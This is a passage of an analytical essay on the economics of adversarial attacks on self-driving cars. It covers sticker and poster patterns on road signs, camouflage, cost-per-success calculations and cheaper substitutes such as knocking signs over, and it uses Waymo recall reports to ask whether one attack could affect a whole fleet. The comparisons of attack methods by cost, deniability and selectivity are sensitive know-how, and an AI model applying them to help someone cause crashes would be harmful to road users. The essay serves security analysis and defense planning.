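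With only three runs per combination, however, some of the 28 failures may be attacks with a moderate success rate. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested cars from only four.

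They think one reason for the failures is that many cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars could detect a sign for one second, lose it from view for a minute, and still keep it in memory until they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear only has to work once.

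Suppose a car has m' separate chances to register a sign, and an attack works with probability x each time. In a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' formulas:

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m'

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)^m'

If x is 50% and there are five chances, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and creating 96.9%. These formulas treat the chances as independent, but a pattern that fools the car at one moment may well fool it at the next, so the real gap is probably smaller.

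Memory can't be the whole explanation. All six versions of the stop-sign attack failed on the one car that showed no memory of signs, while the car on which two versions worked did have that memory. The patterns may have transferred poorly to the other cars' models.

False signs have done much better, as the formulas would suggest. Ma and colleagues tried their posters on two commercial cars, and in 97% of runs the dashboard or central screen showed the false sign, either a speed limit of 5 kilometers per hour or a warning about children crossing. These runs counted as successes whether or not the car braked. In a separate simulation, a false stop sign made a self-driving system stop in all ten runs. A robotaxi with a detailed map might be harder to fool, because it could check the sign against the map.

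So p may be much higher for someone who wants to halt a car than for someone who wants it to run a stop sign. But the evidence comes from just two cars, and success on one car may not carry over to another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. One of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt had also fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars they tested. The two newer studies aren't fully independent, since Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both.

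### Cost per success

Making n placements costs K + n·m and brings n·p successes on average. Dividing the first by the second gives

cost per success = (K + n·m) / (n·p) = K/(n·p) + m/p

This example uses illustrative values of K = $5,000, m = $20 and p = 5%. Placements are cheaper and the chance of success is lower than in the example at the start.

| Placements | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
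|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,020 | 0.05 | $100,400 |
| 10 | $5,200 | 0.5 | $10,400 |
| 100 | $7,000 | 5 | $1,400 |
| 1,000 | $25,000 | 50 | $500 |

The cost per success falls quickly at first, but it can never go below m/p, which is $400 here. Someone who can use a pattern only a few times gets little benefit from repetition. An insurance fraudster who used the same print three times would pay about $33,700 per success, far more than an ordinary staged crash costs. The attacker must also be able to reuse the pattern without redesigning it, which depends on how many passing vehicles it can fool and for how long.

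AI tools would help small attackers most. If they cut the fixed cost K from $5,000 to $2,000, the cost per success would fall by $60,000 for a single placement, $600 for a hundred and $60 for a thousand. Doubling the chance of success, p, would halve the cost per success at any number of placements.

The formula can also reverse Chakraborty and Chen's ranking. Suppose a laser attack costs $15,000 to prepare, including the $10,000 of equipment, plus $100 per attempt for the operators. If it works 20% of the time, a hundred attempts cost $25,000 in total and produce 20 successes, or $1,250 per success. That is slightly less than the sticker's $1,400, although a patch scores 18 times as high as a laser in their ranking.

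None of these figures includes the expected penalty. Adding the $200 per placement assumed in the earlier example would raise the sticker's cost per success over a hundred placements from $1,400 to $5,400.

### When a worse attack is the better choice

An attacker may do better with a crude pattern than with a carefully designed one. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) models this choice as a game in which an attacker and a defender each pick the option with the highest payoff. The game's inputs are 300 combinations of accuracy, resistance to attack and computing cost, taken from experiments with three model designs, two training methods and four attacks in several variations.

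Research has found that low-effort attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice can be rational for an attacker to use. One is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker reuses on many images. Another is a transfer attack refined for only a few steps.

On the road, too, a pattern that costs more to design can cost less per success. Suppose a crude pattern costs $200 to design and works 1% of the time, a careful one costs $5,000 and works 5% of the time, and each placement costs $20. With ten placements, the crude pattern costs an average of $4,000 per success and the careful one $10,400. With 50, both cost $2,400. Beyond that, the careful pattern is cheaper because the attacker wastes fewer posters and trips per success.

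Merkle and colleagues counted computing costs, which are tiny for each additional image. If placement were free, the crude pattern in this example would cost a fifth as much per success, however often the attacker used it. Their result is weaker for road signs because the attacker has to print and put up every poster, but it still applies to someone who plans at most a few dozen placements.

They also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its systems. Robotaxi companies have another reason to prefer secrecy to hardening their models, because hardening can make a model less accurate on ordinary images. Samsinger and colleagues cite a standard defense that lowered a model's accuracy on such images from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculated that the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall unless at least 17% of its inputs are adversarial. Far fewer of the signs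 a robotaxi passes carry an adversarial pattern, so a company would accept that loss of accuracy only if it thought a mistake caused by an attacker was much worse than an ordinary one.

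## Cheaper ways to the same end

An attacker who wants a car to run a stop sign can compute a pattern, print it and stick it on the sign. He can also knock the sign over, which takes a few minutes and no training. Most attackers described so far have a simple substitute like this. A crafted pattern is worth making only if it does something for them that the substitute can't.

### The knocked-over stop sign

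Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticized more than fifty papers on defending image models against small changes to an image. Papers in this field often used the stop sign to show why their work mattered for security. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether someone who wanted a self-driving car to crash would really attack it that way. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

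1. The attacker wants an outcome, such as a crash at a junction. He doesn't care whether a vision model makes an error along the way.
2. He can get that outcome by knocking the sign over, putting a bag over it or covering it with a picture of another sign. All of these take less effort than crafting a pattern, and none requires any knowledge of machine learning.
3. A rational attacker will therefore use one of these methods instead of crafting a pattern.

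They add that a knocked-over sign would fool the model in any light and from any angle, whereas a crafted pattern may not work on the model the car uses.

Suppose knocking over a sign takes 20 minutes, or $10 of labor at $30 an hour, and has a 5% chance of producing the outcome the attacker wants. Each success then costs an average of $200, however many signs he knocks over. The patch in the earlier example also works 5% of the time, but each success costs $100,400 if he places it once and $1,400 if he places it a hundred times. An attacker who plans a hundred placements should choose the patch only if its special properties are worth at least $1,200 per success to him. These figures leave out the risk of punishment, although prosecutors have charged people for removing stop signs.

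*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes the same point about software, where an exploit with a high upfront cost needs many victims to pay off. Knocking over a sign costs almost nothing upfront, so it can pay off with a single victim.

Fooling only the software can even be a disadvantage. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who wants to avoid fines from traffic cameras. He could craft a license plate that the software misreads, but people reviewing the photographs could still read it. Covering the plate in fake mud would stop both from reading it.

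Gilmer and colleagues also point out that self-driving cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs even when no one attacks them. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Even a perfect detector can't find a missing sign, so engineers have to make the car safe without it.

A car that has the junction's stop signs on its map may stop even if a sign is knocked over or hidden by a patch, which is a good reason to doubt that either attack will cause a crash. Knocking over the sign always works against the detector, and it should work against the car at least as often as the patch does, because almost anything that lets a car cope with a missing sign also lets it cope with a hidden one.

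Coping with missing signs doesn't help much against false ones, and an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction in the city, whereas wind damage isn't targeted. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, argues in the same paper that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, as well as on how common they are.

### What attackers of other systems do

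*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines how people attack machine-learning systems in practice. Researchers compute gradients to find which small changes to an image would mislead a model most. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found only six results for "adversarial machine learning" and two for "evasion".

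They then studied a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most common targets. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks, none of which requires computing a gradient, were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

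This is fairly good evidence that simple tricks work, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare. The researchers looked only at pages the system classified with low confidence, and it might have misclassified a well-crafted page with high confidence. They also concede that it is extremely hard to tell from a page how its maker designed it.

Another case study describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a model judges the content of the post. Researchers usually attack only that last model. A robotaxi also has several layers that may correct an error by the camera's model.

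The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two made only 320 queries to the detectors but finished on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see what others did. One person finished alone on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, probably with a script. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the time and expertise an attack takes.

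None of these cases involves driving, and experiments are much slower on a road. At ten minutes per drive past a sign, 320 trials would take 53 hours and 9,982 would take about 1,660 hours, which makes simple methods look even better for an attacker. But the phishers' simple tricks confused the software while the page could still convince people. Removing a stop sign lacks that advantage, because human drivers notice when it is gone.

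Attackers are also slow to replace tools that still work. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that a new exploit has a high fixed cost, so an attacker should wait until the old one no longer earns enough. They tested this on two million records of attacks on computers running Symantec's security software. For about 800 days after a first attack, a computer was no more likely to be attacked through a new flaw than through the old one again. On this view, people who trap robotaxis with cones will keep doing so until the cones stop working.

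Allodi and colleagues model mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar computers. They note that criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards, which requires physical access, update their methods quickly. Robotaxi operators may also fix a weakness faster than millions of computer owners install a patch, which would shorten the wait before attackers change methods. But it is hard to stop a car from obeying traffic cones placed by an attacker, because it needs to obey legitimate ones.

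Some attackers do pay for sophisticated methods. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that in 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones using flaws that had no patch yet. Buyers at these prices want a method that is secret, reliable and exclusive. Most attackers don't need such a method, because a stolen password or a phishing email is often enough. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the cheapest reliable path to their goal. They also warn that public records undercount the most sophisticated attacks, because some leave little trace.

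That warning partly applies to self-driving cars. If someone peeled off a patch after a crash, it might never appear in an incident database. But a robotaxi operator has the car's recordings, so it has a better chance of finding the cause than the owner of a hacked phone.

### When people and software must see different things

The premise that an attacker wants only an outcome is true if the outcome includes everything he cares about. A fraudster wants a crash that an insurer will pay for, and an intelligence service may want a death that nobody investigates. Knocking over a sign might cause a crash without giving either of them what they want.

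A crafted pattern can mislead the software while people see a normal sign, graffiti or a strange shirt. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case in which an attacker needed a change that people couldn't detect at all, and found none. They accepted, though, that a less noticeable change can be easier to deny and can go undiscovered for longer.

Knocking over a stop sign affects everyone who passes. Suppose 2,000 vehicles a day go through a junction and 20 of them are robotaxis. For each robotaxi, 99 human drivers also go through without the sign, so the first crash will probably not involve a robotaxi. Such a crash would not help a campaigner who wants robotaxis banned, and he would have endangered his neighbors. A pattern on the sign would suit him better, because people would still read it as a stop sign. His best simple alternative is to put a cone on a robotaxi's hood, which doesn't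 affect other drivers, though someone has to be there to do it.

Someone who wants to keep robotaxis out of a dead-end street needs an altered sign to go unnoticed for weeks. A crafted poster may not go unnoticed that long, since fewer than half the people Ma and colleagues surveyed thought the new posters looked like part of daily life. An earlier method reached 63%, but 68% of people also saw a stop sign in its images. If people see a stop sign anyway, the attacker could just print a normal one. The best simple alternative is probably an official-looking "Local traffic only" sign, since most people would assume the city had put it up. But it might not work on a robotaxi, and it would turn away some human drivers.

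In a 2023 preprint, Raff, Benaroch and Farris discuss a printed patch for hats that is meant to defeat face recognition. They object that guards who see an obvious sticker on a hat will know that its wearer is hiding something. A strange print on the back of a fraudster's car would raise the same suspicion.

A short seller needs a crash to look like the software's fault. A fallen sign looks accidental, but it gives the operator an excuse. A pattern that passes for graffiti gives the operator no excuse until someone recognizes it. After that, the short seller is worse off than if he had knocked over a sign, because a computed pattern shows that someone meant to cause a crash. His best simple alternative is to publish videos of mistakes the cars make on their own.

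A kidnapper needs the attack to work on one car at a chosen moment. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a way to do this with patches on pedestrians' T-shirts. The attack works only when several pedestrians stand close together, so they can switch it off by moving apart. In some tests the model often classified the pedestrians as a stop sign, but the car still didn't stop. One of the pedestrians could have stopped the car more reliably by stepping into the road.

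Cautious software gives attackers other simple ways to stop a car. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment in which real cars stopped for a "phantom", a flat image of a person, because the developers had tuned the software to prioritize human shapes. Sun and colleagues mention research showing that seemingly harmless conditions on the road can make a cautious planner stop repeatedly. Neither method requires the attacker to compute a pattern for a particular model.

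An attacker can also put the pattern on his own car. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes camouflage that makes a camera-based system misjudge the position of the car wearing it, either to cause unsafe driving or to gain an advantage in traffic. An impatient driver doesn't need camouflage to get a robotaxi to make room for him, because he can already pull out in front of one and expect it to brake. The camouflage makes more sense for a fraudster trying to stage a crash, who needs the robotaxi not to brake. His best simple alternative is to stage the crash with a human-driven car.

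Some attackers need a specific error. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) argues that hiding a sign usually just disrupts service, while making a car misread a stop sign as a sign the attacker chose could cause it to speed up. Someone who wanted a fatal crash could use this attack, but he could also cover the stop sign with an ordinary speed limit sign, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest. Every car's software is built to read ordinary signs, so transfer wouldn't be a problem. However, human drivers would also see the new sign, and someone would soon report it. A near-infrared attack avoids this difficulty because people can't see the light.

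An attacker who needs only one of these properties can therefore usually find a simple method that has it. A crafted pattern suits someone better if they need several at once, such as an intelligence service that wants to kill one passenger and have the public blame the software.

Chakraborty and Chen's risk scores include stealthiness but not selectivity, which is how well an attack avoids affecting anyone but its target. The table below compares attack methods on both. The costs are assumptions consistent with the earlier examples, and the other entries are rough judgments.

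| Method | Cost | Who it affects | Delay before discovery | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocking over a sign | $10 | Every driver | Hours to days | High, since signs fall over by accident |
| Bag over a sign | $10 | Every driver | Hours | Low |
| Ordinary printed sign in the wrong place | $20 | Every driver | Days | Low |
| Cone on the hood | $20 | One robotaxi | Seconds | None |
| Stepping into the road | Nothing | The nearest cars | Seconds | High if done once |
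| Patch on a sign | $5,020, then $20 per placement | Self-driving cars whose model it fools | Days to weeks | High until someone recognizes the pattern, then low |
| Pattern on clothing, a car or a screen | $5,000 or more | Self-driving cars nearby | Until someone reviews the recordings | High until someone recognizes the pattern, then low |

### Should a company pay for a robust model?

If attackers mostly prefer simple methods, a company may waste money by defending against crafted attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies not to build robust models, which adversarial examples can't easily fool. Robust models are less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

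They compare the expected cost of errors for the two kinds of model:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy that the company gives up by using a robust model.
- p here is the share of all inputs that are attacks, not the attacker's chance of success.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error, and c_a is the cost of an error on an attacked input.

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. The expected costs per input are then

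ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

The company breaks even when the two are equal. Canceling what they have in common leaves

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, c_a and c_n cancel. This gives pA − pz = z − pz, so

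z = A·p

With A = 95% and p = 1%, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, before counting the cost of training it.

Other estimates also suggest that attacks have to be fairly common before hardening is worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened model outperforms an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Samsinger and colleagues put the threshold for a different defense at 17%.

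The result changes a great deal if attack errors cost more than ordinary ones, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the borrower may have moved the money out of reach. Let k be the cost of an attack error divided by the cost of an ordinary one. The break-even is then

z = A·p·k / (1 − p + p·k)

(Their printed version of the general formula leaves out a z, but their result for equal costs is correct.)

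Suppose an ordinary misreading of a sign costs a robotaxi company $1 on average, because the next camera frame usually corrects it. Suppose also that one attack error in a thousand causes a fatal crash, which costs the company $10 million. An attack error then costs $10,000 on average, so k is 10,000.

| Cost of an attack error compared with an ordinary one | Accuracy worth giving up if 1% of inputs are attacks | Accuracy worth giving up if one input in a million is an attack |
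|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points | 0.000095 points |
| 100 times as much | 47.7 points | 0.0095 points |
| 10,000 times as much | 94.1 points | 0.94 points |

Attacks on road signs are probably much rarer than one input in a million, since there is no publicly documented patch attack on a robotaxi. But if an error caused by an attack is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, an attack rate of one in a million would justify giving up almost as much accuracy as a 1% rate would if both errors were equally bad.

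Such a high k may not be justified for a car, because an ordinary error can also kill someone. A sign hidden by glare is as dangerous as a sign hidden by stickers. An attack is worse on average mainly because the attacker can choose a dangerous place and fool the car for many frames in a row. A company that gave up a full point of accuracy to prevent rare attacks might cause more deaths through ordinary mistakes than it prevented.

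The formula also counts every attack that the robust model defeats as money saved, which overstates the savings if the attacker then knocks over the sign. If 90% of attackers would switch to a simple method like this and do the same damage, the accuracy worth giving up falls from 0.95 points to about 0.1, assuming equal costs and 1% of inputs attacked.

A company may do better to protect the whole car than just the model. Raff and colleagues recommend adding rules that don't depend on machine learning, among other measures. One such safeguard would be a map that lists the stop signs at each junction. It would help against stickers, bags and fallen signs, while a robust model would help only against stickers.

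Some organizations do need robust models. In the preprint, Raff and colleagues name governments, banks, and companies that supply models for other companies' products. They also describe an antivirus program whose makers had few alternatives to a robust model, because anyone could buy a copy and study it at home. Privately owned cars have the same weakness, since their owners can test patterns on them for as long as they like, whereas Waymo keeps ownership of its robotaxis.

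Raff and colleagues also expect crafted attacks to eventually become the easiest ones left if a company keeps improving its other defenses. For robotaxis, those improvements would mean cars that can get away from people with cones and drive safely through junctions with missing signs.

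## Whether one attack could affect every vehicle running the same model

The robotaxis in a fleet run much the same software, so it is tempting to conclude that anyone who fools one can fool them all. That would make an attack worth far more than the earlier examples suggest. The conclusion combines three claims:

1. Every vehicle with the same model has the same weakness.
2. One design exploits that weakness on all of them, wherever the attacker puts it.
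3. All of them fail at once.

There is good evidence that vehicles running the same model share weaknesses. One attack design might work on many of them, though probably not at every site. But an object placed beside a road can't make a whole fleet fail at once.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worried about many machines sharing the same flaws before robotaxis existed. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which ran on nearly all personal computers. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, which copy themselves from computer to computer, spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but Geer and colleagues argued that more computers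 with the same flaws "cannot help if an attack can reach them all". With self-driving cars, the difficult part for an attacker is getting the attack to every vehicle.

Two years later Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, calculated how little it takes when an infection spreads. Suppose each of y computers has a chance x of catching it from outside, and one infected computer infects all the others. The chance of losing them all is then

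1 − (1 − x)^y

With 5,000 computers, this reaches 50% when x is about 1 in 7,200. With 4,500 robotaxis, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet, x would be about 1 in 6,500. But a sticker doesn't spread from one car to the next, so the calculation applies only if a fooled car can pass the error on. Geer also gave the argument for monoculture, that identical machines let their owner manage risk consistently. For a robotaxi company, this means one correction can work for every car.

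The security expert Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, uses the term "class break" for a flaw that defeats every system of a certain kind. He gives the example of locks in *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2017). Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room and publish the method for people without his skill. If the locks are online, he might open them all at once from another country. A pattern for road signs resembles the hotel card, because somebody still has to carry it to each place.

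Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that researchers usually test a model on images drawn independently from the same source as its training images. An attacker can instead look for an unusual image that causes a mistake and send it every time he uses the system, so even a model that is right 99.9% of the time could be wrong every time for him. Goodfellow's attacker decides what the model receives, but an attacker on a road has to wait for cars to come past, and each one sees his pattern from a slightly different position.

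### Do vehicles with the same model share a weakness?

A vision model is a calculation that uses numbers called weights, which are set during training. Two copies with the same weights give the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding differences. If an image fools the model in one car, an identical image would fool the copy in every other car. In this narrow sense, it is true almost by definition that one attack could affect every vehicle running the same model.

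Waymo's software recalls provide evidence that one flaw can affect every car running the same software. In these recalls, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and corrects it, often without bringing any car to a garage. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The defect appeared with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes wrongly concluded that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

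All 3,067 cars had this defect, but Waymo knew of only 12 related traffic citations, or about one for every 250 cars. Citations miss many incidents, but most of the cars probably never showed the defect, because it only appeared when a car met a school bus in certain circumstances.

Cars in the same fleet don't always run the same version. Waymo installed the correction between November 5 and 17, so for up to 12 days only some cars still had the defect. Whether a car is affected can also depend on its map version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines an earlier recall of 672 vehicles by both their software release and their map version.

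A weakness can also remain when the hardware changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. These vehicles include the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, which have different sets of sensors.

None of these defects came from an attack, and the school-bus and flood defects lay mainly in what the cars did after correctly detecting the bus and the water. The recalls are therefore strong evidence that cars in a fleet share mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would share a mistake caused by an adversarial patch.

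### Would one design work everywhere?

Two cars never receive exactly the same image of a sign. They pass it in different lanes, at different speeds and in different light, and one may have a dirty lens. The stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues tested fooled the same classifier less often from a moving car than in the laboratory.

In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed an attack that depends on the viewing angle. They put a distorted picture of a car on the road surface that looks like a vehicle in the lane to a camera at a certain height and distance. By their geometry, a picture that appears 1 meter high to a camera 2 meters above the road would appear 75 centimeters high to a camera at 1.5 meters. A design made for a tall robotaxi may therefore work less well on a low car that runs the same model.

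An attacker who can't obtain the fleet's model also needs his design to transfer from another one. This can work very well with digital images. Goodfellow reproduces results from 2016 in which researchers computed images to fool four models and then tried them on a fifth. The fifth model classified only 0% to 6% of the images correctly, depending on which model they had left out. An attacker can improve his chances by sending images to the target and training a copy on its outputs, but strangers don't have that kind of access to a robotaxi.

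Shuvo and Hossain also tested whether a picture whose dimensions were chosen using one detector, YOLOv2, would fool others. They tried it on four other detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that the picture fooled the detector all the way from 9 meters to 3 meters.

| Detector | Distance at which the attack became most effective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8 m | 0.714 |
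| SSD | 7 m | 0.536 |
| YOLOv5 | 7 m | 0.524 |
| RetinaNet | 6 m | 0.274 |

Shuvo and Hossain describe this as strong transfer and attribute RetinaNet's low score to its generally poorer accuracy. But the picture shows a car, and it probably transfers because any good detector is supposed to find cars. The result is therefore weak evidence about computed patterns that don't resemble anything. In the same simulator, ShapeShifter, an older attack that alters a stop sign's surface, scored only 0.15. The simulated car also relied on its camera, and they acknowledge that lidar or radar could check whether the "vehicle" has any depth.

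Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred much less well to commercial cars, but two patterns worked every time on one car, which is the best sign that an attack could be reused. Someone who owned that car could test a pattern in private and reasonably expect it to work on other cars of the same make, model and software version. The owner would know less about whether it would work in other places, because Wang and colleagues tested at only one site.

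One design for many vehicles is therefore more plausible for privately owned cars that rely on cameras than for robotaxis.

### How many vehicles a placed object reaches

A patch on a sign affects only the vehicles that drive past it. Suppose robotaxis pass a sign 50 times a day, and each pass has a 10% chance, p, of causing the incident that the attacker wants. (The earlier examples treated each placement as one try, whereas p here is the chance per pass.)

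Let w be the average number of passes up to and including the first success. The attacker always needs one pass, and with probability 1 − p it fails and he is back where he started. So

w = 1 + (1 − p)·w

which gives w = 1/p. With p = 10%, the first incident comes after 10 passes on average, or about five hours if traffic is even throughout the day and night. The chance of at least one incident within a day is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%.

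If the operator removes the patch immediately after the first incident, the attacker causes only one. Even if 10 different cars had passed by then, they would be about 0.2% of a fleet of 4,500, and nine of them would have driven on normally. A pattern that worked on every car would still cause only one incident, because the operator would remove the patch after the first car passed.

How long the patch stays up after the first incident matters much more. If it stays up for t days, the expected total is 1 + 50·p·t incidents.

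| Time until removal | Incidents if p = 1% | Incidents if p = 10% | Incidents if p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One hour | 1.02 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| One day | 1.5 | 6 | 51 |
| One week | 4.5 | 36 | 351 |

These figures treat the passes as independent, but they probably aren't, because cars running the same model approach the same sign along similar paths. In an extreme case, a pattern might work every time at one site in ten and never at the other nine. Its average success rate would still be 10%, but an attacker who chose a site at random would have a 90% chance of never succeeding there. Because the cars share weights, the pattern will probably affect the next car the same way it affected the first, which helps the attacker at a good site but leaves him little chance at a bad one. He would do better to move the pattern every day than to leave it in one place.

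Waymo's cars have repeated a mistake on the same day without any attacker. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five of them drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on April 19, 2026. On May 18, seven entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo didn't report how many of its cars passed the same roadworks correctly, so nobody can calculate what share of them made the mistake. The cones belonged there, so nobody had a reason to remove them after the first car drove through. A patch on a sign could fool several cars in the same way if the operator blamed its software and left the patch in place.

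### When reuse pays

An attack on road signs is only partly scalable. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls attacks such as phishing scalable because their cost barely rises with the number of victims. An attacker can copy the file for free, but putting up 200 posters takes about twice as much work as putting up 100. By contrast, Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* points out that sending 10 million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million.

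If a poster has a 10% chance of causing an incident each time a car passes, and cars pass it 50 times a day, it is almost certain to cause one within a day. The attacker's cost per success is therefore much lower than if only one car went by. Using the same design at another site is worthwhile if one more incident matters more to him than the cost of the poster, his time and the added risk of punishment. This would suit a campaigner who wants robotaxis to make mistakes and doesn't mind where.

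The number of sites the attacker can use depends on how fast the operator responds. Goodfellow observes that if the attacker goes first and the defender can train on the attack, the defender usually wins. Waymo took 56 days to correct its fleet after the first known school-bus incident. If the attacker used one new site a day, a pattern that cost $5,000 to design would cost him $89 per site if the correction took that long, and $2,500 per site if it took two days.

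An attack that works on every car running the same model is much less useful to someone who wants a wealthy victim. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and an attacker can't use a poster to single out a robotaxi carrying a millionaire. A kidnapper would need an attack he could aim, such as a screen on a car driving ahead of the victim's. The thousands of other cars running the same model would be useful to him only for practice.

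### What can stop many vehicles at once

Someone who controls a company's software updates, perhaps through the kind of state access discussed earlier, could reach every car remotely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of them within hours. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 spread more slowly and didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Installing updates gradually gives a company time to notice a problem before every car has it.

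A transmitter that jams or imitates satellite positioning signals affects every receiver within range, whatever model the car runs. It doesn't affect cars in the next city, and a car that finds its position by matching lidar data to a map depends less on those signals.

| Cause | Vehicles affected | Do they fail together? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a sign | Those that drive past | No, one at a time | Someone removes the patch |
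| Jamming or false signals | Those within range | Yes, within that area | Someone finds or turns off the transmitter |
| Faulty update | Those that have installed it | Only when they meet the situation that triggers it, unless the update disables them | The company installs a correction |
| Control of the company's software | Possibly the whole fleet | Yes | The company regains control |

Most real mass stalls have happened when many cars met the same condition at once. On December 20, 2025, a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymos stopped at junctions across the city. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, but that some had asked remote staff for confirmation, and a spike in these requests caused a backlog. Cars in different places were held up because they depended on the same staff, even though their perception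 had not failed.

Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymos ran out of charge in gridlock and blocked traffic in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reported that dozens were stuck in traffic. Four dozen would be just over 1% of the fleet. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. More such cases are likely as the fleet grows. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars repeatedly met situations they had no script for.

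An attacker could try to reproduce the effect of the blackout by causing many small problems at once and overloading the remote staff. Patches would do this slowly, because each one has no effect until a car encounters it, while fifty people with traffic cones could do it in minutes.

### How quickly fixes reach the fleet

The other recalls from 2025 and 2026 also covered large groups of vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles with older software. A defect in that software could make them hit chains and gates, and Waymo had corrected all of them by December 26, 2024, according to *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025). Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two recalls on one day in November 2026, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One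 concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, and the other closed freeway lanes.

| Defect | Vehicles | Limits on where cars drove | Corrected software on every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | None reported | Seven weeks after the corrected release |
| School buses | 3,067 | None reported | 56 days after the first known incident |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | The same day | Still in development when Waymo filed its report in May 2026 |
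| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | From April 2026, tightened in May | 79 days after the first incident Waymo reviewed |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway trips withdrawn in November 2026 | No final correction by November 30 |

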